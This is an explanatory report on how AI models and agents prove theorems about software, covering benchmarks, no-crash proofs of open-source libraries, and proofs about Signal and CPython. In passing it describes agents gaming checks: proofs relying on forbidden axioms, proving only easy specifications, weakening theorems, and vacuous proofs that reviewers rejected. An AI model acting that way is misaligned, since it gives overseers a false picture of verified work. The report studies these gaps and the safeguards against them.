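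The training made a large difference. The small trained model proved 70% of a sample of 200 theorems, while DeepSeek v3.2, a general model, proved 5.5% when it wrote whole proofs. Adding tree search, a supply of similar proof steps and Sledgehammer raised DeepSeek's rate to 52%, at roughly $4.10 per theorem.

This system also did worse on theorems with longer human proofs. It proved roughly four in five theorems, but those account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines.

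He and colleagues also estimate that their system saves 79.8% of an expert's proof-writing effort. They gave the system the first part of the human proof, in steps of 10%, and recorded how much it needed before it could finish. If it needed the first 30%, they counted a saving of 70%. But 77.6 of the 79.8 points come from theorems it proved with no help, and the calculation gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof. Even when given 90% of the human proof, the system failed on 14% of the theorems. The 36.2% figure, which is based on line counts, is a better guide to effort but still a rough one.

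In the failures that He and colleagues examined, 61% of Isabelle's error messages concerned a lemma, command or constant that did not exist. GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake in 2024. Most of the failed searches got more than ten steps into a proof before the budget ran out.

### A code agent on whole lemmas

An agent that can search a project's files can check that a lemma exists before citing it, which may explain part of the jump in scores that came with code agents. He and colleagues had asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove a seL4 theorem whose human proof has three steps. The models had only the prompt, with no web access. Both invented lemmas and failed, even after several rounds of error messages.

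Kan and colleagues let Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, read the project's source files but blocked its access to the internet and to earlier versions of the files. Besides the 4,257 Iris lemmas, they tested it on 217 lemmas about types in Rust's standard library, such as `Arc`, which lets several threads share ownership of a value, and `Mutex`, which lets only one thread use a value at a time. A proof about a type like these has to hold for every order in which the threads might act and keep track of which thread may access which part of memory. The agent proved all 217 lemmas, 73% of them on the first attempt.

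It also proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a Rocq library about regular languages, the sets of strings that simple search patterns can describe. Rango, an earlier system, proved about one in eight of them. Other machine-learning systems for Rocq, published between 2019 and 2026, proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, which consisted almost entirely of single-threaded programs.

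The agent took about five minutes on average to prove an Iris lemma, but the slowest took 4.7 hours, and one reglang lemma took 5.8 hours. One Iris lemma needed 28 retries, close to the limit of 30, so the agent would have missed its perfect score with a limit below 28.

Length seems to be less of an obstacle for the strongest models than it was for the small trained ones. Kan and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 reliably wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, matched Opus on 40 lemmas with short proofs but took about seven times as long. It often used up its retries and failed on proofs longer than about fifty lines.

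### Goals from C programs

Zhao and colleagues tested LemmaNet, the system that writes helper lemmas, on two existing collections of goals that a verification tool had generated from C programs. One has 641 goals from 131 programs averaging 43 lines. The other has 300 goals from larger projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and a 5,044-line program that reads security certificates. LemmaNet used GPT-5.2 and stopped after ten minutes or 100 steps on each goal.

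It proved 298 of the 641 goals (46%) and 66 of the 300 from the larger projects (22%). Zhao and colleagues compared it with AutoRocq, the agent it extends, which proved 247 and 40. CoqHammer, which uses solvers and no language model, proved 85 and 38. On the larger projects, AutoRocq did hardly better than this tool, which has no model fees.

On the first collection, LemmaNet cost an average of $0.12 per goal for writing helper lemmas in advance and $0.36 per goal for the proof attempt. On the second, it cost $0.17 and $1.03. If these averages include the failed attempts, each proved goal cost about $1.03 on the first collection and $5.45 on the second. These figures don't include the cost of proving the 577 goals that LemmaNet left unproved.

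### Starting from a specification

Tegmark and Omohundro based their 2023 forecast on mathematics scores and had no equivalent for software. Tegmark later helped create one, presented in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Vericoding means having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In one task, the function must take two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits, and return a valid list whose value is their sum. The model has to write the function and prove that it meets this requirement. For most tasks, the model had five attempts and saw the verifier's errors after each.

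Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. This order is unsurprising, since Lean leaves less of the proof to a solver. But the tasks differed between languages, so the gaps may partly reflect differences in difficulty. The researchers also inspected a sample of the specifications that a model had translated between languages and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

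*AlgoVeri* avoids unequal tasks by posing the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the earlier Dafny rate, which suggests that many of the vericoding tasks were easy. In the forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a programmer describes adding 26 tasks in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. A model running on a desktop computer solved 25 of them. The programmer's test script now rejects any answer for which the verifier generated no goals, because the programmer had once accepted such an answer by mistake.

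Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an easier task, from DafnyBench, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In this task, the model receives a finished Dafny program and only has to restore the missing annotations. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of problems solved by at least one of the tested models. The best single model solved about 89%, a gain of about 21 points instead of 28.

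Newer scores vary widely with how researchers run the models. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 14.7%. For most tasks, each model had five tries, and both had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5.4 solved 21.7% of a group of 189 tasks that is apparently VERINA, which CoCo-Prover solved completely. The two tests may have had different requirements, but a newer model with better tools probably accounts for much of the difference.

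By October 2026, agents had solved nearly all the problems in some of these tests. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a run on the 50 VeriContest Rust problems whose published proofs are longest, adding between 527 and 1,777 lines to the program. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of them in Verus, at a median cost of $0.92 and a median time of about six minutes. Each proof took at most seven rounds with the verifier.

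The number of successes also depends on the rules for counting them. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 100 Lean tasks, close to the maximum, under a benchmark's own rules. The count fell to 89 when the researchers excluded proofs that relied on forbidden axioms.

### Could the models have remembered the proofs?

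The proofs of seL4, Iris and reglang have been public for years, so a model's training data may include them. Kan and colleagues cut their agent off from the internet, which stops it from looking up proofs, but it could still reproduce any that the model memorized during training.

Several studies compared the new proofs with the originals. Of AutoReal's successful seL4 proofs, 93.55% differed from the human version. In a study by He and colleagues, the system's longer proofs resembled the originals less, and only 16.7% of its one- and two-line proofs were identical to the originals. Kan and colleagues say that their agent's proofs differ from those in Iris, apart from trivial one-line cases.

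This is good evidence that the models did not copy whole proofs. It is weaker evidence that they had memorized nothing useful, because the hard part of a proof is often a single idea, such as which lemma to apply or which invariant to use. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* includes this caveat about its own results. The Verus proofs were published in May 2026, before Opus 5.5 was released, and a model trained on them might have memorized an invariant even if it wrote the rest itself.

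Theorems without a published proof make a better test because a model is less likely to have memorized their proofs. Zhao and colleagues know of no public proofs for either of LemmaNet's two collections, and its scores on them are far below those of Kan and colleagues' agent. The gap does not show how much memorization contributes, because LemmaNet also used a different model, had at most ten minutes per goal, and worked on goals full of detail about C's memory. Kan and colleagues' agent also proved all 72 lemmas from a part of Iris that nobody had yet ported to Lean. No Lean proofs of these lemmas existed for the model to memorize, but Rocq proofs of much the same facts did.

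### What the tests supply

The table shows how much help each system had. The studies used different theorems, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Study | Help beyond the statement | Limit per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 on Selene, 2024 | Five sample proofs | 5 tries | 27% of 340 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoReal, 2026 | Training on other seL4 proofs; the definitions and lemmas the human proof used | 256 tries | 52% of 660 |
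| He and colleagues, 2026 | Training on other seL4 proofs; Isabelle's response to every step | 2 hours | 77.6% |
| Kan and colleagues, 2026 | The project's source files, with the target proofs removed | 30 retries | All 4,257 in Iris, 217 for Rust and 318 in reglang |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | The C program and its annotations | 10 minutes or 100 steps | 46% of 641 and 22% of 300 |

In every row, people had already written the specification. In the tests on seL4, Iris, the Rust library and reglang, they had also divided the argument into lemmas, put the lemmas in a workable order and built the library the proofs use. For `copy`, such a test would give the invariant that `i` ≤ `n` and `n` ≤ `cap`, and the model would only have to prove that each pass through the loop preserves it. The model would not have to notice that `n` ≤ `cap` was missing. Invariants took most of the effort in the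 first stage of the seL4 proof.

In the Dafny and Verus tests, the model has to do more of this itself, since it must find the loop invariants. However, most of the vericoding tasks require only one function. In one version of *Vero* (2026), the benchmark built from whole code repositories, the agent has to write the code as well as the proofs. A task counts as solved only when the agent has proved every specification in it. The paper's reason is that an agent can raise a partial score by proving the easy specifications while leaving unproved one that its code violates.

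Almost all the theorems in these tests are also true, because somebody had already proved them. He and colleagues found genuine counterexamples in 23 of 241 failed searches, probably because an assumption was lost when researchers extracted the theorem from seL4. False goals are common in a new project, and the seL4 proof led to hundreds of corrections to the specifications. An agent working on unverified code has to recognise false goals and work out whether the program or the specification is wrong, which tests built from finished proofs rarely require.

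## What happened when a model verified 123 open-source libraries?

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved 239 programs from 123 open-source libraries free of crashes, within stated limits. Nobody had split the proofs into lemmas beforehand, and some of the code contained bugs, so some of the goals Claude faced were false. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the two companies argue that ordinary defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, and that formal verification, long impractical for most real projects, is now feasible.

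### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Galois had warned that most software has no specification to prove. Anthropic and Theorem got around this by using tests that other people had already written. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether they crash, a technique called fuzzing. The input reaches the library through a fuzz-test entry point, a small program written for the purpose. An entry point for `copy` could look like this:

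```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char buf[64];
    copy(buf, 64, (const char *)data, size);
    assert(size > 64 || memcmp(buf, data, size) == 0);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different `data`. The assertion stops the program if an input fits in the buffer but the copy differs from the original.

The same few lines can serve as a specification if "on the inputs tried" is changed to "on every input". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

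For each entry point, the work went roughly as follows:

1. A compiler turns the entry point, the library and the C library it depends on into a single RISC-V program.
2. A theorem in Rocq states that this program exits normally on every input under 64 MB.
3. Claude tries to prove the theorem. If it finds a bug, it patches the code and tries to prove the patched version.
4. Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects the result.

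The strength of such a theorem depends on the test. A version of `copy` that always returned immediately would pass without the assertion but fail with it, so an entry point with good assertions also requires some functional correctness. Many entry points call the library without checking the result.

### Proving the compiled program

The theorems concern machine code. A compiler might translate `copy` into these nine RISC-V instructions, with `dst`, `cap`, `src` and `n` arriving in the registers `a0` to `a3`:

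```
copy:
    bltu a1, a3, done     # return if cap < n
    beqz a3, done         # return if n is 0
    add  a4, a2, a3       # a4 = end of the source
loop:
    lbu  a5, 0(a2)        # read a byte
    sb   a5, 0(a0)        # write it
    addi a2, a2, 1
    addi a0, a0, 1
    bne  a2, a4, loop     # repeat until the end
done:
    ret
```

The compiler removed the variable `i` because moving the two pointers is more efficient, so the invariant has to reintroduce it. At the top of each pass, there must be some `i` < `n` such that `a0` holds `dst` + `i`, `a2` holds `src` + `i` and `a4` holds `src` + `n`, with `n` ≤ `cap` as before. The proof must also show that none of these additions exceeds 2^64 and wraps round to a small address.

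Memory is harder to reason about in machine code too. The formal model of C used for seL4 kept local variables separate from the rest of memory, but machine code has a single memory, which also holds functions' return addresses. The proof therefore has to show that `buf` does not overlap anything the program will need later.

In exchange, users no longer have to trust the compiler or a formal model of C. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, the main advantage is that existing software can be verified without rewriting it in a language designed for proof. De Moura's zlib example, by contrast, began with a complete rewrite of the compression library in Lean.

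### The size of the result

Claude wrote about a billion lines of Rocq, of which about 180 million ended up in accepted proofs. OpenNET reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, the nine instructions of `copy` would need about 300 lines, far more than the short argument about the C version.

As with xv6, the number of lines is a poor measure of the human work replaced. Many of the 239 programs probably contain the same C library code, so the total may also include similar proofs many times.

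The elapsed time is more informative. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. Fifteen people signed the write-up, including Nickolai Zeldovich, who helped build the verified file system FSCQ. If all fifteen had worked full time for four weeks, they would have spent a little over one person-year, compared with 11 for the proof of seL4. The comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the seL4 proof establishes functional correctness and the few weeks may not include earlier work on tools and formal models.

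Rocq took between 30 minutes and several hours to check each proof. Even at 30 minutes each, checking all 239 one after another would take about five days, though different machines can check different programs at once. A developer who re-checked a proof after every code change would wait much longer than for an ordinary test suite.

### Bugs and patches

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. Some were logic errors, and others let certain inputs overflow a buffer. One of the overflow vulnerabilities, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, is now listed as CVE-2026-56132. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

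When a proof fails, the agent has to work out whether the code is wrong or the invariant is too weak. Fuzz tests make this easier to tell than in most proofs, because anyone can run the entry point on the suspicious input and see what happens.

A proof about a patched library doesn't cover the copies already installed, so users benefit only once the maintainers accept and distribute the patch. The no-crash property also puts few limits on what the patch can change. If a patch made libexpat reject every file containing some rare feature, it would remove a crash in the code for that feature, and the theorem would still hold. The library's other tests, or a maintainer reading the patch, would have to catch the lost feature.

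### cJSON

cJSON is a small C library for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Claude's proof for an entry point to its parser, which involves 391 lines of C, came to about 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C. The proof of seL4 needed 23.

Only about a tenth of those 630,000 lines concerned cJSON, and the rest dealt with the other code in the compiled program. cJSON's parser calls the C library to allocate memory whenever it finds a new value and to convert text such as `3.14` into a number. A fault in the memory allocator would crash the program just as surely as a fault in cJSON. Start-up code runs before the parser does, and further code reads the input from the operating system. The program was statically linked, which means that the compiler tools had copied all the library code it needs into one file, so the theorem covered every instruction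 that could run.

The figures are reasonably consistent. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, 630,000 lines corresponds to a program of about 19,000 instructions. The cJSON part is a tenth of that, or 1,900 instructions. That is about five for each of its 391 lines of C, which is plausible for a compiler. The cJSON part took about 160 lines of proof per line of C, close to the 190 for xv6, another proof by AI agents about compiled RISC-V code.

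Someone verifying cJSON from its source code would normally assume that the memory allocator and the number conversion work as documented. A few lines of assumptions then replace more than half a million lines of proof. But the proof can miss bugs in the code it makes assumptions about, such as the overflow in Lean's runtime that the proof of the Lean compression library did not cover. A proof of the whole compiled program would have had to cover that code. This takes extra work, but programs that use the same C library can share much of the proof about it.

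### A standard, a processor and an interpreter

The 239 theorems are mostly about what programs must not do. Anthropic and Theorem also tried stronger properties on a few pieces of code.

Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. The earlier theorem about the Lean version, that decompression undoes compression, would also hold for a compressor with a private format that no other program could read. A proof against the standard rules this out. The new proof also applies to code that people already use and that was not written with proof in mind. By Galois's criteria, though, zlib is a favourable case for verification. Google DeepMind's proofs for Signal, which came a month later, concern a larger and messier body of code.

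Claude also wrote a formal description of x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. Any proof that used this description would depend on its accuracy, so someone would need to compare the description with other implementations, as the xv6 researchers did for a much simpler processor.

In the last of these experiments, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. OpenNET reports that the team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches all came from known edge cases.

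The team also planted seven bugs in the interpreter to compare the two methods. Random testing missed five of them, but the proof detected all seven by failing on each one.

This difference is to be expected for rare bugs. If one random program in ten million triggers a given bug, the chance that 1.7 million tests all miss it is about 84%. Seven bugs are too few to estimate how much better proofs do in general, and people chose where to plant them. The test also provides no evidence about mistakes in the formal description of Python. If the description gave the wrong result for some operation, an interpreter that followed it would give the same wrong result, and the proof would still succeed. Only the random tests, which compared the interpreter with CPython, could expose such a mistake.

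### What the no-crash proofs leave out

According to EconoTimes, the theorems model a RISC-V processor with a model of Linux and a fixed memory budget, running one single-threaded, statically linked program. OpenNET reports that they don't cover faults between threads, dynamic linking, or hardware that misbehaves. A program with less memory than the model provides could also take a path that the proof doesn't cover.

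Few people run these libraries on such a machine. As Anthropic acknowledges, most use x86 or ARM processors and load a different C library, glibc, when the program starts. The proofs are still good evidence about the source code, since most C bugs appear on any processor, but some bugs depend on the processor. For example, on Linux, C's `char` type is unsigned on RISC-V and signed on x86. If a parser uses a `char` from its input as an index into a table of 256 entries, the byte 200 selects entry 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it becomes −56, and the program reads memory before the start of the table. The proof for the RISC-V program would be correct, but the parser would still be vulnerable on most servers.

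There are 239 entry points for the 123 libraries, about two each, and a theorem covers only the ways its entry point uses the library. The entry point for `copy` above always passes a 64-byte buffer, so a proof of it would not rule out a bug that appears only when `cap` is 65,536, or a program elsewhere that calls `copy` with the wrong `cap`. "123 verified libraries" would therefore be a misleading summary, although two entry points may well cover the riskiest code, because people write fuzz tests for the functions they consider exposed to attackers. The programmer Alperen Keles makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. He is nevertheless very optimistic about the field, and cites the billion lines of Rocq as evidence that AI has brought it into the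 mainstream.

Outsiders can check part of the work. Anthropic invited independent verification and, according to EconoTimes, is publishing selected materials, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the previously unreleased trusted components, and specifications for entry points that Claude failed to prove. Proofs that followed a patch are not on that list, perhaps because they would point attackers to bugs that maintainers have yet to fix. Others can try newer models on the unproved specifications. The figure of 239 counts only successes, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many entry points Claude attempted.

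### Zellic's proof on x86

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a first answer to whether the approach works on common machines. Zellic and its partner V12 had begun building a formal model in Lean of 64-bit x86 programs running under Linux in mid-September. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete run of a program linked with glibc, from when Linux starts the program, through glibc's setup, memory allocation, and reading and writing, until the program exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

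Zellic's team, like Anthropic's, chose to work on compiled programs. Leip argues that machine code is simpler to model than a programming language, so there is less to trust, and that a machine-code model covers both hand-written machine code and the output of any compiler.

glibc makes this much harder than musl, the small C library in the RISC-V programs. A plain C program on x86 executes roughly ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main`, the function where the programmer's own code begins. One reason is that glibc contains several versions of common functions and picks one to suit the processor. During start-up it calls `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. For the processor that Zellic used, glibc picks a hand-optimised version with 316 instructions, 45 jumps and 12 places where it can return. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four jumps and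 one return.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86, one particular CPU |
| C library | musl | glibc |
| Linking | Static | Static |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Property | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | A specified ending for every run that reaches `main` |
| Extent | 239 programs from 123 libraries | A research preview with proofs about a few programs |
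| Time | A few weeks | About six weeks from the start of the project to publication |

Zellic's theorem allows a run to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, although it restricts what the program may do before then, such as what it may print. A crash at that stage is usually less dangerous than a later one because the program has not yet begun to read its input. But the exception weakens the theorem. If a mistake in the model made every run get stuck before `main`, the statement about runs that reach `main` would be true but useless. Running the model on an actual program and seeing it reach `main` would rule this out.

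The theorem also assumes that the processor is the one in Zellic's development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and that nobody has changed glibc's optional settings. The assumption about the processor is the most restrictive. On a different processor, glibc may pick a different version of `strcmp`, and the proof about the 316 instructions would no longer apply. Covering the processors in ordinary use would require proving that each version glibc might choose compares text correctly, but every program that calls `strcmp` could reuse those proofs.

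Leip's model handles x86 and glibc but leaves out threads and dynamic linking, as Anthropic's does. It also requires the program to load at a fixed address in memory, but many Linux distributions build programs that can load at a random address, to make attacks harder. A proof for such a program would have to hold wherever Linux placed it.

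## Can models prove that a program does what it should?

The no-crash theorems of October 2026 would also hold for a messaging program that exited normally but sent every message unencrypted. Models have also proved more demanding properties of real code. Some proofs show that a program computes the right answer, and in November Google DeepMind announced proofs that Signal's code protects messages from attackers. These proofs need more detailed specifications, and some apply to a copy of the program rather than the program people run.

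### From crashes to attackers

Consider a program that encrypts messages. Its no-crash specification mentions only the program: on every input, it exits normally. Functional correctness also needs a formal description of the right answer, such as a published encryption standard rewritten as a mathematical function. For every key `k` and message `m`, the specification would require:

```
program(k, m) = standard(k, m)
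```

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes applying this approach to SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library. Developers write new code in Rust, which rules out many memory errors, and then prove in Lean that the code matches a specification derived from the standard.

Models can now do this work cheaply once someone has written contracts that specify what the code should do. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses, without changing the library's code. Given the contracts and a library of trusted facts, full functional verification took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees. An earlier proof of curve25519-dalek existed, so the model may have seen parts of it. CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified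 implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher.

A protocol can be insecure even if its cipher is correct. ChaCha20 turns a key and a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, into a stream of bytes, and combines the stream with the message bit by bit. If a program uses the same key and nonce for two messages, every call to the cipher can still match the standard, but the same stream hides both messages. An eavesdropper can cancel the stream by combining the two encrypted texts, and anyone who knows one message can then read the other. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports nonce reuse in hpke-rs, a library that some of Signal's code depends on. The library comes from Cryspen, which specialises in verified cryptography. Symbolic Software is in dispute with Cryspen, but reports that Cryspen's chief executive merged Symbolic Software's fixes.

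A specification of a protocol's security must therefore describe several computers, the network between them, and an attacker. It must also state which keys the attacker may steal and when, and what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers typically define confidentiality as a game. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, the program encrypts one, chosen by a coin toss, and the attacker guesses which. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the attacker's advantage is |*p* − 1/2|, which is 0 for random guessing. The theorem puts a tiny upper limit on this advantage for every attacker with realistic computing power.

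Researchers had already proved such theorems about Signal's design. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, used two automated tools to analyse the protocol that sets up a conversation, and worked with Signal's developers to fix the issues they found. But programmers could still make mistakes when turning a sound design into code.

### How AlphaProof Code works

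Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, proves security properties of compiled code. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe four parts:

1. A person guides an agent that writes the specifications in Lean. Experts reviewed every one before the proving began, according to Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*.
2. A formal model describes the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture that most phones use.
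3. A team of agents, running on Google's Gemini Carbon model, writes the proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it proves the approved statement.

The last step prevents an agent from succeeding by weakening the theorem. The division of labour closely resembles that of the gatekeeper Dalrymple proposed in 2024. A messaging library is easier to verify than the power grids Dalrymple had in mind, because a processor manual describes a chip far more exactly than any document describes a power grid.

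### What the agents proved about Signal

DeepMind applied the system to libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. The proofs cover two parts of it, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a shared key, using both elliptic curves and a method designed to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the key as the conversation goes on.

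In a simplified ratchet, both devices replace the current key `k` with `H(k)` after each message and delete `k`. Nobody can feasibly reverse the function `H`, so a thief who copies the tenth key can't work back to the ninth, and earlier messages stay secret. The thief can compute the eleventh, however, so the devices also regularly exchange fresh secrets and mix them into the key.

Chaudhuri and colleagues name four properties that the agents proved:

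- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the key that the two devices agree on.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from someone really does come from that person.
- Forward secrecy: stealing today's keys does not reveal yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the devices have exchanged fresh secrets without interference.

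Forward secrecy shows why functional correctness isn't enough. A program that saved its old keys would encrypt every message as the standard requires, but a thief could use the saved keys to read the whole conversation.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes two kinds of proof. The computational proofs, which address ordinary attackers, work with actual bits and probabilities and rest on stated assumptions about the underlying ciphers. They cover message confidentiality and authenticity, forward secrecy, and post-compromise security. A separate symbolic proof covers handshake secrecy against an attacker who might record messages now and decrypt them later with a future quantum computer.

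A symbolic proof assumes that an attacker can intercept, change and send messages but cannot break the cryptography itself, as positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification* explains. This approach catches flaws in how the protocol uses its ciphers but misses attacks that exploit a small weakness in one of them, so the quantum result is the weaker of the two results.

To check whether their theorems could detect real bugs, the researchers restored two previously fixed bugs in test versions of the program. The agents then proved that each version violated a symbolic security theorem. Proving a violation is stronger evidence of a bug than failing to prove the theorem, since an agent can fail merely because it lacks a lemma. It also shows that the symbolic theorems are not so weak that every program would satisfy them. But two bugs are a small sample, and the reported test did not involve the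 computational theorems.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says "over three million", perhaps because it counts fewer of the files. As with the October proofs, neither figure shows much about the labour saved.

The time the work took, four weeks, is more informative. The German article *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (Schock, 2026) reports that DeepMind contrasts this with the years that expert teams used to need for such work. But four weeks is elapsed time, which doesn't show how many people worked on the project or how much computing the agents used. EconoTimes adds that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If that means the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to look at.

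### What the Signal theorems assume

Amazon Web Services (2026) proves its own cryptographic routines correct against models of AArch64 and x86-64. It asks whether the specifications for such proofs match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound.

The third question is the easiest to answer for Signal. DeepMind has published the Lean code, so anyone with enough computing power can recheck it, including with an independent checker. The second question depends on the accuracy of the AArch64 model. Researchers found 35 discrepancies by comparing the RISC-V model behind the xv6 proof with other implementations, and AArch64 is a larger architecture.

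The specifications and the AArch64 model total about 26,000 lines, nearly the same as the definitions and processor model behind the xv6 theorem. People have to get these lines right, because no proof checks them. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take a person about 260 hours. The proof is still far longer, at about 250 lines for each of these.

The first question matters most, because the theorems cover less than "Signal is verified" suggests. DeepMind proved them about a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, an article from VPNLab, lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from clues such as running time) as outside the proof. DeepMind did not verify WhatsApp's software, which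 uses the same protocol. Phones also run a different compiled program, so their users depend on another compiler having translated the same source code correctly.

Leaving out key generation is a large exception, because even otherwise perfect encryption protects nothing if an attacker can guess the keys. Debian, a Linux distribution, once made a faulty change to the cryptographic library OpenSSL that made the keys it generated guessable.

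Ganglani notes that the proofs also don't cover crashes. A program that crashes before sending anything reveals no messages, so it can satisfy every secrecy theorem. A messaging app therefore needs the October no-crash theorems as well as the security theorems.

According to the VPNLab article, the work found no new flaws in the code it covered, which is plausible for a small library that cryptographers have studied for years. The next project, on a much larger and less studied program, had a very different result.

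### Copying CPython into Lean

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, has hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large library written in Python. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 agents to write a Lean version of each function and prove theorems about it. By 9 November the project had 613,318 lines of Lean, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The share is 35% for built-in types but only 10% for the core of the interpreter.

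Each function goes through four steps:

1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages.
2. The agents run the copy and real Python side by side on at least 50,000 inputs chosen to cause trouble. Any difference means that the copy is wrong.
3. An agent states something that should always be true of the function and proves it. If the statement turns out to be false, the agent proves that instead.
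4. A second agent, which did none of the work, compares the result with the original and tries to break it.

One example is the C function that counts the numbers in a Python `range`. For a positive step, it computes 1 + (`hi` − 1 − `lo`) / `step`, rounding the division down. For `range(0, 10, 3)` this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy's numbers also wrap round to 0 after 2^64 − 1, as C's unsigned numbers do. A copy that used mathematical integers would match the C on small inputs but could hide a bug that occurs only when a number wraps round.

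Writing useful theorems was harder than proving them. In the first attempt, the agents proved at least one thing about every function, but a separate review accepted fewer than half of the functions it examined. One proof might show that any number the function returns is at least zero, which is also true of a version that always crashes or one that is off by one when counting down. Reviewers now ask whether a broken version of the function could pass. In one file, the first review accepted none of 142 functions, and the fifth accepted 135. Reviewers also withdraw a proof that turns out to be wrong about real Python, along with everything that relied on it. In another file, this reduced the number of accepted functions from 35 to 29 of 39 over four reviews.

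The project produced 418 bug reports, about one for every ten accepted functions. Andrews and Zhang consider most of the bugs minor, but about 55 allow an ordinary Python program to damage memory or crash the interpreter. Because CPython is so widely used, these reports are valuable even without the proofs.

### Why a copy is a weaker link

Lean can check that a theorem about the copy is true, but not that the copy behaves like the C code. The evidence that the two behave alike comes from testing and review, the methods that formal verification was supposed to improve on. If a copy differs from the original on one input in a million, 50,000 random tests would miss the difference about 95% of the time. Tests with inputs chosen to expose errors should do better, but only for the kinds of errors that someone anticipated.

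The earlier function `copy` shows how a mismatch between a Lean model and the C code could go unnoticed. An agent might write a Lean version that takes a list of bytes and returns a new list, and prove that the two lists are equal. The two Lean lists can never overlap, but a C caller could pass a destination that starts one byte after the source. The loop would then overwrite each later source byte before reading it, and fill the destination with copies of the first byte. The theorem would still be true, and the tests would pass if they all used separate buffers, so neither would reveal the bug.

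A proof about machine code avoids this, because its formal model has a single memory in which the two regions can overlap. The agent would have to prove that they never overlap, or the theorem would have to include this as an explicit assumption. The machine model can also contain mistakes, but all proofs share one model, whereas each of CPython's copied functions can introduce its own mistakes.

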